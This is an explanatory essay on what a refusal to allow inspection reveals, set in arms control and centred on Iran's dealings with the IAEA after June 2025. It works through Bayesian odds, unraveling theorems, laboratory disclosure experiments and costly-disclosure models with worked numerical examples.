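# What a refusal to disclose reveals in arms control and AI verification: the game theory and the record

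## How a refusal can count as evidence

In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Iran has not let the agency's inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

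Arms control has long faced the question of whether a refusal to disclose shows that a state is breaking the rules, and the same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. The inspected party is the state or company that has to show its compliance. The accuser is the state or body that demands disclosure and decides how to respond if it gets none. The inspected party can refuse by saying no, by blocking inspectors from a site, or by giving an answer that contains no information.

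Game theorists have studied the broader problem of inspection since the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty et al., 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The first such models dealt with a nuclear test ban. After 1968, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) led researchers to focus on accounting for nuclear material. From 1985, treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons led them to include the politics of inspection in their models.

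### Evidence and assurance

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps its agreement. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) describes a process in which one side collects data (by visiting sites, counting missiles or recording seismic waves), analyses them, concludes whether the other side complied, and acts on that conclusion. Verification is meant to catch violations early, reassure each side while the other complies, and deter a party that might cheat if nobody were looking.

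A refusal counts as evidence only when what is being asked for is verifiable and a violator could not produce it. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), Iranian officials told the IAEA of their "firm commitment" to resume safeguards, the agency's system of reports and inspections, once conditions permit. A government building a bomb could give the same assurance just as easily, so the assurance alone should not change anyone's assessment. By contrast, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) includes uranium figures that inspectors could check. The agency estimates that in mid-June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. Because it has not had access since, the agency cannot give any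 figure for the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

A refusal to disclose might be informative because a party can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot forge it. Such evidence is limited, though, because a state can show inspectors what is in a building much more easily than it can show them that there is no other building.

### Declining an offer and breaching a duty

Iran has done both. Its safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, obliges it to report on its nuclear material and to admit inspectors to the sites it has declared. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more information and more places, but Iran, which signed it in December 2003, never brought it into force. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. Stopping was closer to withdrawing a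 favour than to breaking an obligation, although the distinction is not clear-cut, because United Nations Security Council resolutions call on Iran to follow the protocol and ratify it.

Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether war excuses Iran from carrying out its safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) and says that no circumstances permit a suspension. Iran argued in a February 2026 letter that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

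If a party has a duty to admit inspectors and shuts them out, it has already broken one rule. Whether it has also broken the rule that the inspections protect is a separate question. The IAEA's Board of Governors treated the two separately on 12 June 2025. It found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted, which left open whether any had been. In the calculations that follow, "violation" means a breach of the underlying rule, such as secret work on a forbidden weapon.

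### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a refusal, the odds rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) becomes

$$\frac{P(V \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid V)}{P(R \mid C)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(C)}$$

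where V stands for violating, C for complying and R for refusing. The last fraction is the prior odds of violation, before the refusal. The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, after it. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier a violator is to refuse than a compliant party.

Suppose the accuser initially puts the probability of a violation at 20%, violators refuse to disclose 90% of the time, and compliant parties refuse 30% of the time. The prior odds of a violation are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the likelihood ratio for a refusal is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A refusal therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

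Counting the parties gives the same answer. Of 100 such parties, 20 are violating and 18 of these refuse, while 80 are complying and 24 of these refuse. Violators therefore account for 18 of the 42 refusals, or about 43%. A refusal more than doubles the probability of a violation, from 20%, but a party that refuses is still more likely to be complying.

Only two of the 58 parties that agree to an inspection are violators, so agreement lowers the probability of violation to about 3% before the inspectors have looked at anything. The probabilities of violation after refusal and after agreement, weighted by how often each response occurs, must average to the original 20%. An accuser who treats refusal as a sign of guilt and agreement as a sign that the party has moved the evidence learns nothing from either response.

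To judge how strongly a refusal suggests a violation, we need to know how often innocent states refuse as well as how often violators do. The table keeps the violators' refusal rate at 90% and varies the innocent states' rate, for three different prior probabilities of violation.

| Compliant parties refuse | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
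| 90% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 83% | 96% | 99% |

Much of the diplomatic argument over Iran is about which row applies. The four Western governments cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away. If he is right, that removes one innocent explanation for the refusal, and the likelihood ratio goes up. Iranian officials have offered other explanations, including the American president's threats of further attack. They also worry about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, Associated Press reported, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. A state that expects more bombs has reason to hide its remaining uranium whether or not it wants a weapon. Bomb damage cannot explain the whole pattern. The IAEA lists 13 declared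 facilities that the strikes of June 2025 did not affect, but in the months before its June 2026 report, inspectors saw only those at the Bushehr power plant.

The rows of the table show why sensible people can disagree about the same refusal. O'Neill (1991) makes this point about treaty evidence generally in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Two groups may agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach opposite conclusions, without either being irrational, because they started from different priors.

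A posterior also leaves open what the accuser should do. O'Neill puts a value on each of four outcomes (accusing a violator, accusing a compliant party, and failing to accuse either one) and has the accuser choose whichever course has the higher expected value. Rearranging that condition gives a threshold. The accuser should act when

$$\frac{P(V \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} > \frac{\text{loss from a false accusation}}{\text{loss from a missed violation}}$$

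If a false accusation does twice the harm of a missed violation, an accusation is justified only when the probability of violation exceeds 67%, so a refusal that puts it at 43% is not enough. If a missed violation does twice the harm of a false accusation, the threshold falls to 33%, and the same refusal justifies an accusation.

### Why nobody can simply assume the refusal rates

The 90% and 30% figures were assumed. An accuser cannot estimate the real values one at a time because the quantities in such a calculation are, as O'Neill describes them, entangled. For instance, a better monitoring system makes cheating less likely, which changes the prior the accuser should use when interpreting that system's output.

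Interpreting a refusal is circular. What an accuser takes a refusal to mean depends on how often compliant parties refuse. That depends on what happens to parties that refuse, which in turn depends on what the accuser takes a refusal to mean.

Expecting punishment for a refusal can be self-fulfilling, and so can expecting none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prior is still 20%, violators still refuse 90% of the time, and the accuser punishes a refusal only if the probability of violation is at least 50%. Compliant parties refuse 10% of the time when they expect punishment and 60% of the time when they do not. If everyone expects punishment, the probability of violation after a refusal is 69%, so the accuser punishes. If nobody expects it, the probability is only 27%, so the accuser does not.

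In this setting, the worked example's 30% refusal rate among compliant parties cannot last. The accuser would not punish a refusal that implied only a 43% chance of a violation. Compliant parties would notice, and their refusal rate would rise to 60%.

An equilibrium lasts because each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the accuser's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how parties actually behave. The invented case has the two equilibria just described and a third, in which the accuser punishes some refusals at random and compliant parties refuse 22.5% of the time, which keeps the posterior probability of a violation after a refusal at exactly 50%. A refusal can therefore be strong or weak evidence depending on what the parties expect, even when the payoffs are the same.

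Harsher punishment does not always make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. A threat to bomb states that refuse inspections makes refusing dangerous, but it also makes allowing them dangerous if the inspection reports would help the attacker choose targets. Compliant states may then refuse more often than before.

### Types, separating and pooling

A party's type is what it privately knows about itself. Weissenberger distinguishes three types. Violators would cheat under any available detection system, compliers keep the treaty regardless, and deterrables would like to cheat but will comply if the risk of exposure is high enough. The accuser does not know which type it faces and assigns a probability to each.

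In that model, as in O'Neill's, the inspected party can comply or violate, but it cannot turn the inspectors away. A model of refusal has to add that move. It usually also has to include in the party's type the harm that disclosure would do to it even if it were fully compliant. The 30% of compliant parties that refuse are then those for whom opening up would hurt more than the penalty for refusing. The 10% of violators that let inspectors in may be betting that the inspectors will find nothing.

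In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so the act reveals the type. If every violator refuses and no compliant party does, a single refusal proves a violation. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the accuser learns nothing from a refusal. The head count above, in which 18 violators and 24 compliant parties refuse, is an example of partial pooling.

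Even when refusals perfectly separate two types of party, the types may not be violators and compliant parties. Suppose that every party with valuable secrets refuses to disclose, every party without them discloses, and such secrets are as common among compliant parties as among violators. A refusal then shows that a party has valuable secrets but doesn't change the probability that it is a violator.

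If every type admits the inspectors, both refusal rates are zero, and Bayes' rule can't determine what the accuser should believe after an unexpected refusal. The modeller has to stipulate that belief, and the choice can greatly affect the model's results.

Violators may behave differently from other states less often than intuition suggests. *Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions* (Helfstein 2009) models states that decide how far to cooperate with nuclear inspectors, where effective inspections require them to give up secrecy or other opportunities. In this model, states that seek nuclear weapons cooperate to a different degree from other states only when the prior likelihood of a weapons programme is high and punishment is moderate.

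### Four views of silence

Theorists and practitioners have defended four views of what a refusal means, and each depends on how often compliant parties refuse. The first treats refusal as an admission, which assumes that compliant parties hardly ever refuse. Grossman and Milgrom supported this view in 1981 with an argument known as unraveling, which shows that when a party can prove any true claim, all its information is revealed in equilibrium. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their results. The second view is that compliant parties refuse when the drawbacks of openness are too great. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring thorough enough to establish a state's compliance can also threaten its security, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* raises a similar worry about monitoring the most advanced AI. The third view treats refusal as a deterrent.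 A state without the weapon may then refuse as readily as a state that has it, because an enemy's doubt protects both. The fourth view is that refusal reflects the demand, so the accuser determines how often compliant parties refuse by choosing what to ask for. O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile agreements by calling for unambiguous verification. In a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Krass reported a similar suspicion that complaints about verifiability were a cover for opposing an agreement, but he insisted that most arms control proposals do raise genuine concerns about verification.

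## The case that silence is an admission

Economists developed the argument that silence is an admission while studying job seekers, takeover bids and boxes of fruit. Sellers usually know more than buyers about what is for sale. Buyers who cannot tell good items from bad will pay only for average quality, so sellers with above-average items do badly. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if these sellers can certify their quality instead of leaving the market. Those with the best items certify first. That lowers the average quality of the uncertified items, which gives the sellers of the next best a reason to certify too, and the process "unravels from the top down".

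Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied disclosure in company takeovers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended their result to a single seller whose customers have no experience of the seller and will never come back. Such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, and may label it vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

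### Five types and one invitation

Suppose an accuser invites a party to open its nuclear sites, and the party is equally likely to be any of five types, ranked by the severity of their violations. A party of severity 0 complies fully. At severity 1 it has filed its reports late, at 2 it has undeclared equipment, at 3 it has undeclared nuclear material, and at 4 it is building a weapon. If the party lets inspectors in, they learn its exact severity and the accuser sets a penalty to match. If the party refuses, the accuser bases the penalty on the average severity of the types it expects to refuse.

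If every type refused, the accuser would expect a severity of 2. By disclosing, the compliant party could cut its penalty from 2 to 0, and the late filer from 2 to 1. Once those two disclosed, the accuser would expect a higher severity from anyone who still refused.

| Severity of the parties still refusing | Severity the accuser expects | Who would now gain by opening up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
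| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | nobody |

The weapon builder gets a penalty of 4 either way, so it may as well refuse. No other type refuses, so a single refusal proves the gravest violation, however unlikely the accuser thought it beforehand. The steps need not play out in real time, because each party can work through them before it answers. The accuser also needs no record of past refusals. Grossman stresses that buyers reach their conclusion only by asking which sellers would profit from saying nothing.

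The reasoning does not require exactly five types, or types that are equally common. In any group of refusing parties that differ in severity, the average is worse than the best member, so the best member gains by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a proof that skips the steps. Write $t$ for a party's true severity and $e(t)$ for the accuser's estimate of it after the party has responded. Any party can secure an estimate of exactly $t$ by opening up completely, so no party will settle for a worse one:

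$$e(t) \le t \quad \text{for every type}$$

An accuser who reasons correctly is right on average, so

$$E[e(t)] = E[t]$$

If the accuser's estimate of one type were too favorable, its estimate of another would have to be too harsh to balance it, and the first condition rules that out. The accuser therefore estimates every type correctly. This holds for vague or partial answers as well as for silence. If a state opens three of its four buildings, the accuser assumes the worst about the fourth. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

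In its strongest form, the argument makes compulsory inspection unnecessary. Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie, and in his model a ban on lying is enough. Under an arms control treaty, the accuser could likewise request access without having a right to it, and draw its conclusions from who refused.

### What the argument requires of an inspection

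The evidence has to be verifiable, like the weight of a diamond in Grossman's account and unlike a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, built this requirement into a more general model, in which several parties can make verifiable statements to one another before playing a game. They give sufficient conditions for full revelation and examples in which it fails. According to Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, full revelation in that model requires a separate verifiable message for each type. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, explains that unraveling typically fails when some types have no message that distinguishes them from all others.

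Inspectors can verify the uranium in a declared store more easily than the absence of a secret plant. If a state builds weapons at a secret site, it can open its declared sites as readily as a compliant state can. A refusal then suggests a problem at the declared sites, while the worst offender is among the parties that agreed to inspection.

Inspectors also make mistakes. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents full separation. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* replies that full separation is still possible once the model includes buyers' decision whether to buy.

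Grossman makes a second argument, about sellers who cannot prove their quality directly. Such a seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers will infer that anyone offering less has something to hide. A state could similarly accept a severe automatic penalty for any violation that was discovered. But a car warranty works because the owner will notice when the car breaks down, whereas a hidden weapons programme may never be discovered, or may be discovered only once the state is too well armed for anyone to enforce the penalty.

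Disclosure must also impose little or no burden, and how much the argument can tolerate depends on the accuser's prior. Suppose that 96 of every 100 parties comply fully and the other four types have one party each. If all of them refuse, the accuser expects an average severity of only 0.1. A compliant party then gains a tenth of a step on the scale by disclosing. If the burden outweighs that gain, it will refuse and the chain never starts. The argument is therefore most fragile when the accuser begins with the most trust. Models of disclosure costs start from this weakness.

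Silence is an admission only if the accuser knows that the party has the evidence. In Milgrom's model the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." But governments lose records, and a state whose plants have been bombed may not know what is left in them. Suppose that parties fall into five equally common types, from severity 0 (fully compliant) to severity 4, and that 30% of each type have no usable evidence. If the accuser cannot tell which ones they are, parties of severity 0, 1 and 2 that have evidence still disclose it, but those of severity 3 and 4 refuse because they can pass for parties that have none. The average severity behind a refusal falls from 4 to about 2.7, and roughly one refusal in ten comes from a fully compliant party.

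Inspectors may be unable to take in everything a party could show them. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those reported. A state that can choose which five buildings inspectors visit would likewise choose its cleanest five. The accuser should think less well of the other buildings, but it cannot treat their omission as a confession, because even a compliant state would have to leave them out.

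A party can also avoid having bad evidence by never running the tests that might produce it. In Escudé's model, the sender secretly decides what to find out and then what to pass on. If the sender can prove something better than what the receiver already believed, the receiver learns everything the sender found, but the sender can still gain by choosing what not to find out.

Every type must also prefer to look compliant, which a state that relies on its enemies' doubts does not.

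Finally, the accuser must be sceptical of silence and willing to change its mind when a party discloses, and the party must expect both. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the seller says nothing useful. He rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on whatever the seller proves. Real accusers do not always do this. If a government has already decided that a state is guilty and will dismiss a clean inspection as a trick, a compliant state gains nothing by admitting inspectors, so its refusal is uninformative.

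The accuser's private information causes a subtler problem. Harbaugh and To consider senders whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who can prove only that they pass a standard of 0.4. The receiver also has a private hint, such as a rumour, which is more likely to be favourable for better senders. Suppose nobody normally discloses, and the receiver would assume that anyone who unexpectedly did had barely passed. A sender who barely passes can then expect a rating of about 0.47 if they keep quiet, but only 0.4 if they disclose. Better senders lose even more by disclosing, since the hint is more likely to favour them, so they all keep quiet. If the standard is above 0.5, or if there are enough grades to separate the senders finely, they all disclose.

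Harbaugh and To found a similar pattern among economists with doctorates. Only 6 of 128 at universities with doctoral programmes used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at universities without them. A state with a good reputation might likewise turn down an easy inspection because volunteering could make it look anxious. It would have less reason to turn down a demanding one.

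### How people read silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason as the theorem predicts. In their main experiment, at a Harvard Business School laboratory, they paired 324 subjects anonymously and at random in each of 45 rounds, with one member of each pair as sender and the other as receiver. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to the sender, who could either report the true number or report nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was.

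A 5 in this game corresponds to full compliance and a 1 to the most serious violation. Reports were free and always true, everyone knew the sender had seen the number, and every sender wanted a high guess. The open question was how sceptical the receivers would be. In theory, senders should report every number except possibly a 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender reports nothing.

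Some subjects kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds. Others switched roles at random, also without feedback. The rest switched roles and saw, after each round, the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the guess and their own earnings.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
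| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Average true number when the sender skipped | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender skipped | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders with high numbers almost always reported them, but senders with low numbers often did not. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when a sender stayed silent. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards how often senders had reported each number, those in the fixed-role sessions estimated on average that senders with a 2 had reported it 27% of the time, when the actual rate was 42%. They therefore overestimated how likely a silent sender was to have a 2.

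In the fixed-role sessions, senders believed that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, close to the true figure of 2.24. Jin and colleagues calculate that a sender with a 2 therefore maximised expected earnings by withholding it. In the inspection example, the party with undeclared nuclear material would refuse alongside the weapon builder, because the accuser would treat both more leniently than they deserved.

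This leniency also makes silence weaker evidence. In the fixed-role sessions, senders with a 1 stayed silent 89% of the time and other senders 21% of the time on average, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Silence therefore raised the probability that the sender had a 1 from 20% to about 51%. A receiver who trusted the theorem and guessed 1 after every silence would have been too harsh nearly half the time. Given how these senders behaved, the most profitable guess was 1.5. Jin and colleagues rightly emphasise that receivers were too trusting, but their figures are equally strong evidence against assuming the worst from every silence.

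Part of the gap may have nothing to do with inference. Receivers in the fixed-role sessions who could see that the number was 1 still guessed 1.25 on average, though it cost them money. Jin and colleagues suspect that these receivers felt sorry for senders who had disclosed a low number. Mistakes near the bottom of the scale can also only raise a guess. Neither explanation accounts for the receivers' mistaken beliefs about how often senders reported a 2.

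### What repairs the error

Higher stakes did not help receivers. Jin and colleagues had the fixed-role subjects play once more for ten times the money, against a computer that copied earlier opponents, and receivers' percentage losses hardly changed. Playing both roles did not help either. Many subjects who shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. In separate sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, the withheld numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average.

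Prompt feedback did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who learned the truth after every round guessed 1.50 on average after a silence, against a true average of 1.46. Receivers without feedback still guessed between 0.4 and 0.6 too high. Senders with feedback also adjusted, and in the last five rounds they reported every 3 and two-thirds of the 2s. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence on full unraveling, which slightly overstates the result because senders still hid a third of the 2s. Even so, the likelihood ratio for a 1 had risen to about 10, and roughly 72% of silences now came from senders with a 1.

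General statistics were no substitute for repeated feedback. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the subjects who had changed roles how often senders in their session had reported each number. In an early draft, the researchers concluded that these figures improved receivers' guesses, but in their 2018 revision they found no significant effect. In the version published in 2021, they say that many receivers are too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback".

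Other laboratory experiments have come closer to complete unraveling. Jin and colleagues review a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers could reveal an item's quality or make buyers bid for it blind. Both the quality and the prices of the blind items unraveled. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz reported in 1999 that behaviour in another market experiment also converged on the theoretical prediction. Buyers may learn scepticism quickly in markets, because the most optimistic bidder in an auction tends to win and overpay. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases, which makes it harder to tell what drove disclosure.

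Some people stay silent for reasons the theorem leaves out. In a 2009 experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, senders could tell the truth, lie or say nothing, and some said nothing even though it cost them money.

Outside the laboratory, voluntary disclosure is usually far from complete. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences do not fully account for this. Luca and Smith found in 2015 that business schools with lower rankings were less likely to display them on their websites. Both results fit the theory's prediction that parties with worse news are more likely to stay silent. Restaurants fit it less well. Most do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and Harbaugh and To point out that this includes many with an A. Inattentive diners or a fear of seeming to boast could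 explain this, and field data of this kind cannot easily separate the two explanations.

### From students to governments

The subjects in the main experiment, about 71% of them undergraduates, guessed numbers for an average payment of under $27, whereas a foreign ministry has analysts, intelligence reports and months to think. Jin and colleagues say that the size of the effect is hard to carry over to other settings, and nobody should expect a government to be off by the same half point.

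The results on feedback probably transfer better, because they concern the conditions under which people learn. The subjects who learned to read silence saw the truth within moments in each round. An accuser in arms control may wait years to find out what a refusal concealed, and may never find out. The few cases it sees also differ greatly. It does have a record of who refused and what later came to light, but that record resembles the general statistics that failed to help the students. The students' experience of both roles suggests that officials who have spent their careers hiding their own country's programmes may not be much better at reading the silence of others.

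The students had no history with their opponents and no reason to fear them. A government facing a rival may err towards suspicion instead, as American officials did in 2003 when they treated Iraqi obstruction as proof of guilt. In theory, such suspicion should push compliant states to open up, since refusing does them more harm. But this works only if they expect the accuser to believe what the inspectors find.

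## The case that costly disclosure excuses silence

A compliant party may refuse inspectors even if it expects the accuser to believe their report, because an inspection can do the party more harm than a clean report does it good. Inspectors might see a military secret, or a competitor might learn a valuable design. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia's 1983 paper on company managers each add a cost of disclosure to the unraveling argument, and in both models unraveling stops before every party discloses.

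### Where the chain stops

Suppose parties' records are spread evenly between 0 (the worst violator) and 1 (full compliance). Each party knows its own record $x$ and can prove it at cost $c$. A party that discloses gets a payoff of $x - c$. A silent party gets the average record of all silent parties, because that is the accuser's best estimate of its record.

The better a party's record, the more it gains by disclosing, so there is a cut-off $T$ above which parties disclose and below which they stay silent. A party exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way. That gives the condition that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives for companies:

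$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T]$$

When records are spread evenly, the silent parties average $T/2$. So $T - c = T/2$, and

$$T = 2c$$

If disclosure costs 0.1, parties with records below 0.2 stay silent and the accuser rates them all at 0.1. This underrates a party with a record of 0.15, but disclosing the record would leave that party with only 0.05. If disclosure costs 0.3, the cut-off is 0.6 and some of the silent parties have above-average records. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses and the accuser learns nothing from silence.

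*Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that in Verrecchia's model, traders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or good news that is not good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. The manager discloses only news above a cut-off, which rises with that cost. If the cost is zero, everyone discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

The lower the cost of disclosure, the less it excuses silence. Suppose that a record below 0.1 counts as a violation, so that 10% of parties are violators. If disclosure costs 0.1, silence raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 50%. If it costs 0.3, silence raises the probability only to about 17%. An accuser therefore needs to know how large the cost is compared with what the party would gain from a clean report.

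Disclosure in this model is also wasteful, because it changes which parties get good ratings but leaves the average rating at 0.5. If disclosure costs 0.25, half the parties disclose, and the average party is 0.125 worse off than if nobody had. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and found no support for making it compulsory.

*A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient or Excessive* (Celik, 2014) traces Jovanovic's objection to compulsory disclosure to the assumption that customers buy the same amount whatever they learn. If the information affects how much they buy, there can be too little voluntary disclosure. The objection is weaker in arms control, where information may prevent a needless war or expose a bomb programme, although compliant parties still bear the cost of disclosure.

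### Parties with nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers would withhold information whose release would not affect their company's future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, managers with bad news stay silent and pass for managers who have no information, as parties did in the earlier example of missing evidence.

Let $p$ be the share of parties that have no evidence. Their average record is 0.5, because having no evidence is unrelated to how well they have behaved. The other silent parties have evidence but have records below the cut-off. A party at the cut-off again does equally well either way, so

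$$T = \frac{0.5\,p + (1-p)\,T \times T/2}{p + (1-p)\,T}$$

The cut-off is $T = \sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the share of parties with no evidence. If half of all parties have no evidence, those that have it stay silent when their record is below about 0.41, and about 71% of silent parties have no evidence. If only 1% have no evidence, the cut-off falls to about 0.09, but that 1% makes up a tenth of silent parties.

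In this model, every party with evidence of an above-average record discloses it. The accuser always rates silent parties below average, because their records are a mix of average and worse ones, so anyone who can prove a better record gains by doing so. But if disclosure is costly, a party with a very good record can have reason to stay silent.

It therefore matters which excuse a party offers. Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model fits better when disclosure costs little and outsiders cannot tell what managers know. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), whom Smith cites, found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times, and attributed this to a wish to protect commercially sensitive information. A disclosure cost is a plausible explanation if a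 party refuses only requests for sensitive details, but a poor one if the party refuses a request that would reveal nothing sensitive.

### An illustration with violators and compliant parties

This example applies the same reasoning to an accusation, using invented numbers. The prior probability of a violation is 20%. Violators always refuse to disclose. Compliant parties can clear themselves completely by disclosing, but their costs of doing so are spread evenly between 0 and $C$, and the accuser cannot observe them.

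Let $m$ be the probability of violation after a refusal, and $S$ the penalty for a certain violation. The accuser scales the penalty for refusing to its suspicion, so a party that refuses pays $mS$. A compliant party refuses if opening up would cost it more than that. The share of compliant parties that refuse is therefore $1 - mS/C$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$m = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - mS/C)}$$

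The bracket is zero once $mS$ exceeds $C$, because every compliant party then discloses. The probability $m$ appears on both sides of the equation because of the circularity described earlier, and an equilibrium is a value of $m$ that makes the two sides equal.

| $S/C$ | Probability of violation after a refusal | Compliant parties that refuse | Average loss to a compliant party |
|---|---|---|---|
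| 0.5 | 22% | 89% | 0.10 $C$ |
| 1.5 | 33% | 50% | 0.38 $C$ |
| 1.5 | 50% (unstable) | 25% | 0.47 $C$ |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 $C$ |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 $C$ |

If the penalty for refusing is small compared with the harm from disclosure, most compliant parties refuse, so a refusal is very weak evidence of a violation, raising its probability only from 20% to about 22%.

If $S/C$ is 1.5, there are three equilibria, as in the earlier example of self-fulfilling punishment. If the accuser initially thinks a party that refuses has a 60% chance of being a violator, 90% of compliant parties disclose to avoid the resulting penalty, so the correct probability is about 71%. Once the accuser updates to 71%, the penalty exceeds $C$, every compliant party discloses, and from then on only violators refuse. If the accuser starts at 40% instead, its estimate gradually falls to one third. The equilibrium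 at 50% is unstable because any deviation from it grows.

An accuser that treats every refusal as proof of guilt can therefore make that assumption true, because only violators will then refuse. Its record will contain no false accusations, but that record doesn't show that refusal would have proved guilt if the accuser had been more lenient.

The harsh reading makes the accuser more accurate but harms compliant parties. Out of 100 parties, 80 comply. Under the lenient reading, 40 of these disclose and 40 refuse and accept a penalty of $0.5C$. Under the harsh reading, those last 40 disclose too and lose an average of $0.75C$. The most exposed of them loses twice as much as before. A count of wrongful penalties leaves out this harm, because it comes from the secrets that innocent parties gave up.

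The harsh reading does let the accuser identify every violator, and it triples the penalty violators face, which might deter some of them. The illustration leaves out deterrence because it fixes the share of violators at 20%.

Raising the penalty can abruptly change what a refusal implies. The harsh equilibrium becomes possible once $S/C$ reaches 1, and the lenient one disappears once $S/C$ passes about 1.56, leaving only the harsh one. At that second threshold, the probability of a violation given a refusal can jump from 40% to 100%.

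A lower prior widens the range of $S/C$ over which both equilibria are possible. If only 5% of parties are violators, the range runs from 1 to about 5.3. Within it, a refusal may imply that the probability of a violation is no more than 10%, or that a violation is certain, depending on which equilibrium the parties expect. Expectations therefore matter most when the accuser has little other reason for suspicion.

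The certainty depends on every compliant party being willing to disclose if the penalty for refusing is high enough. Suppose that one in ten of them could not disclose under any penalty, perhaps because its records had burned. A refusal would then imply at most a 71% chance of violation. Eight of every 28 parties that refused would be compliant, and they would face the same heavy penalty as the violators.

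### When unraveling returns

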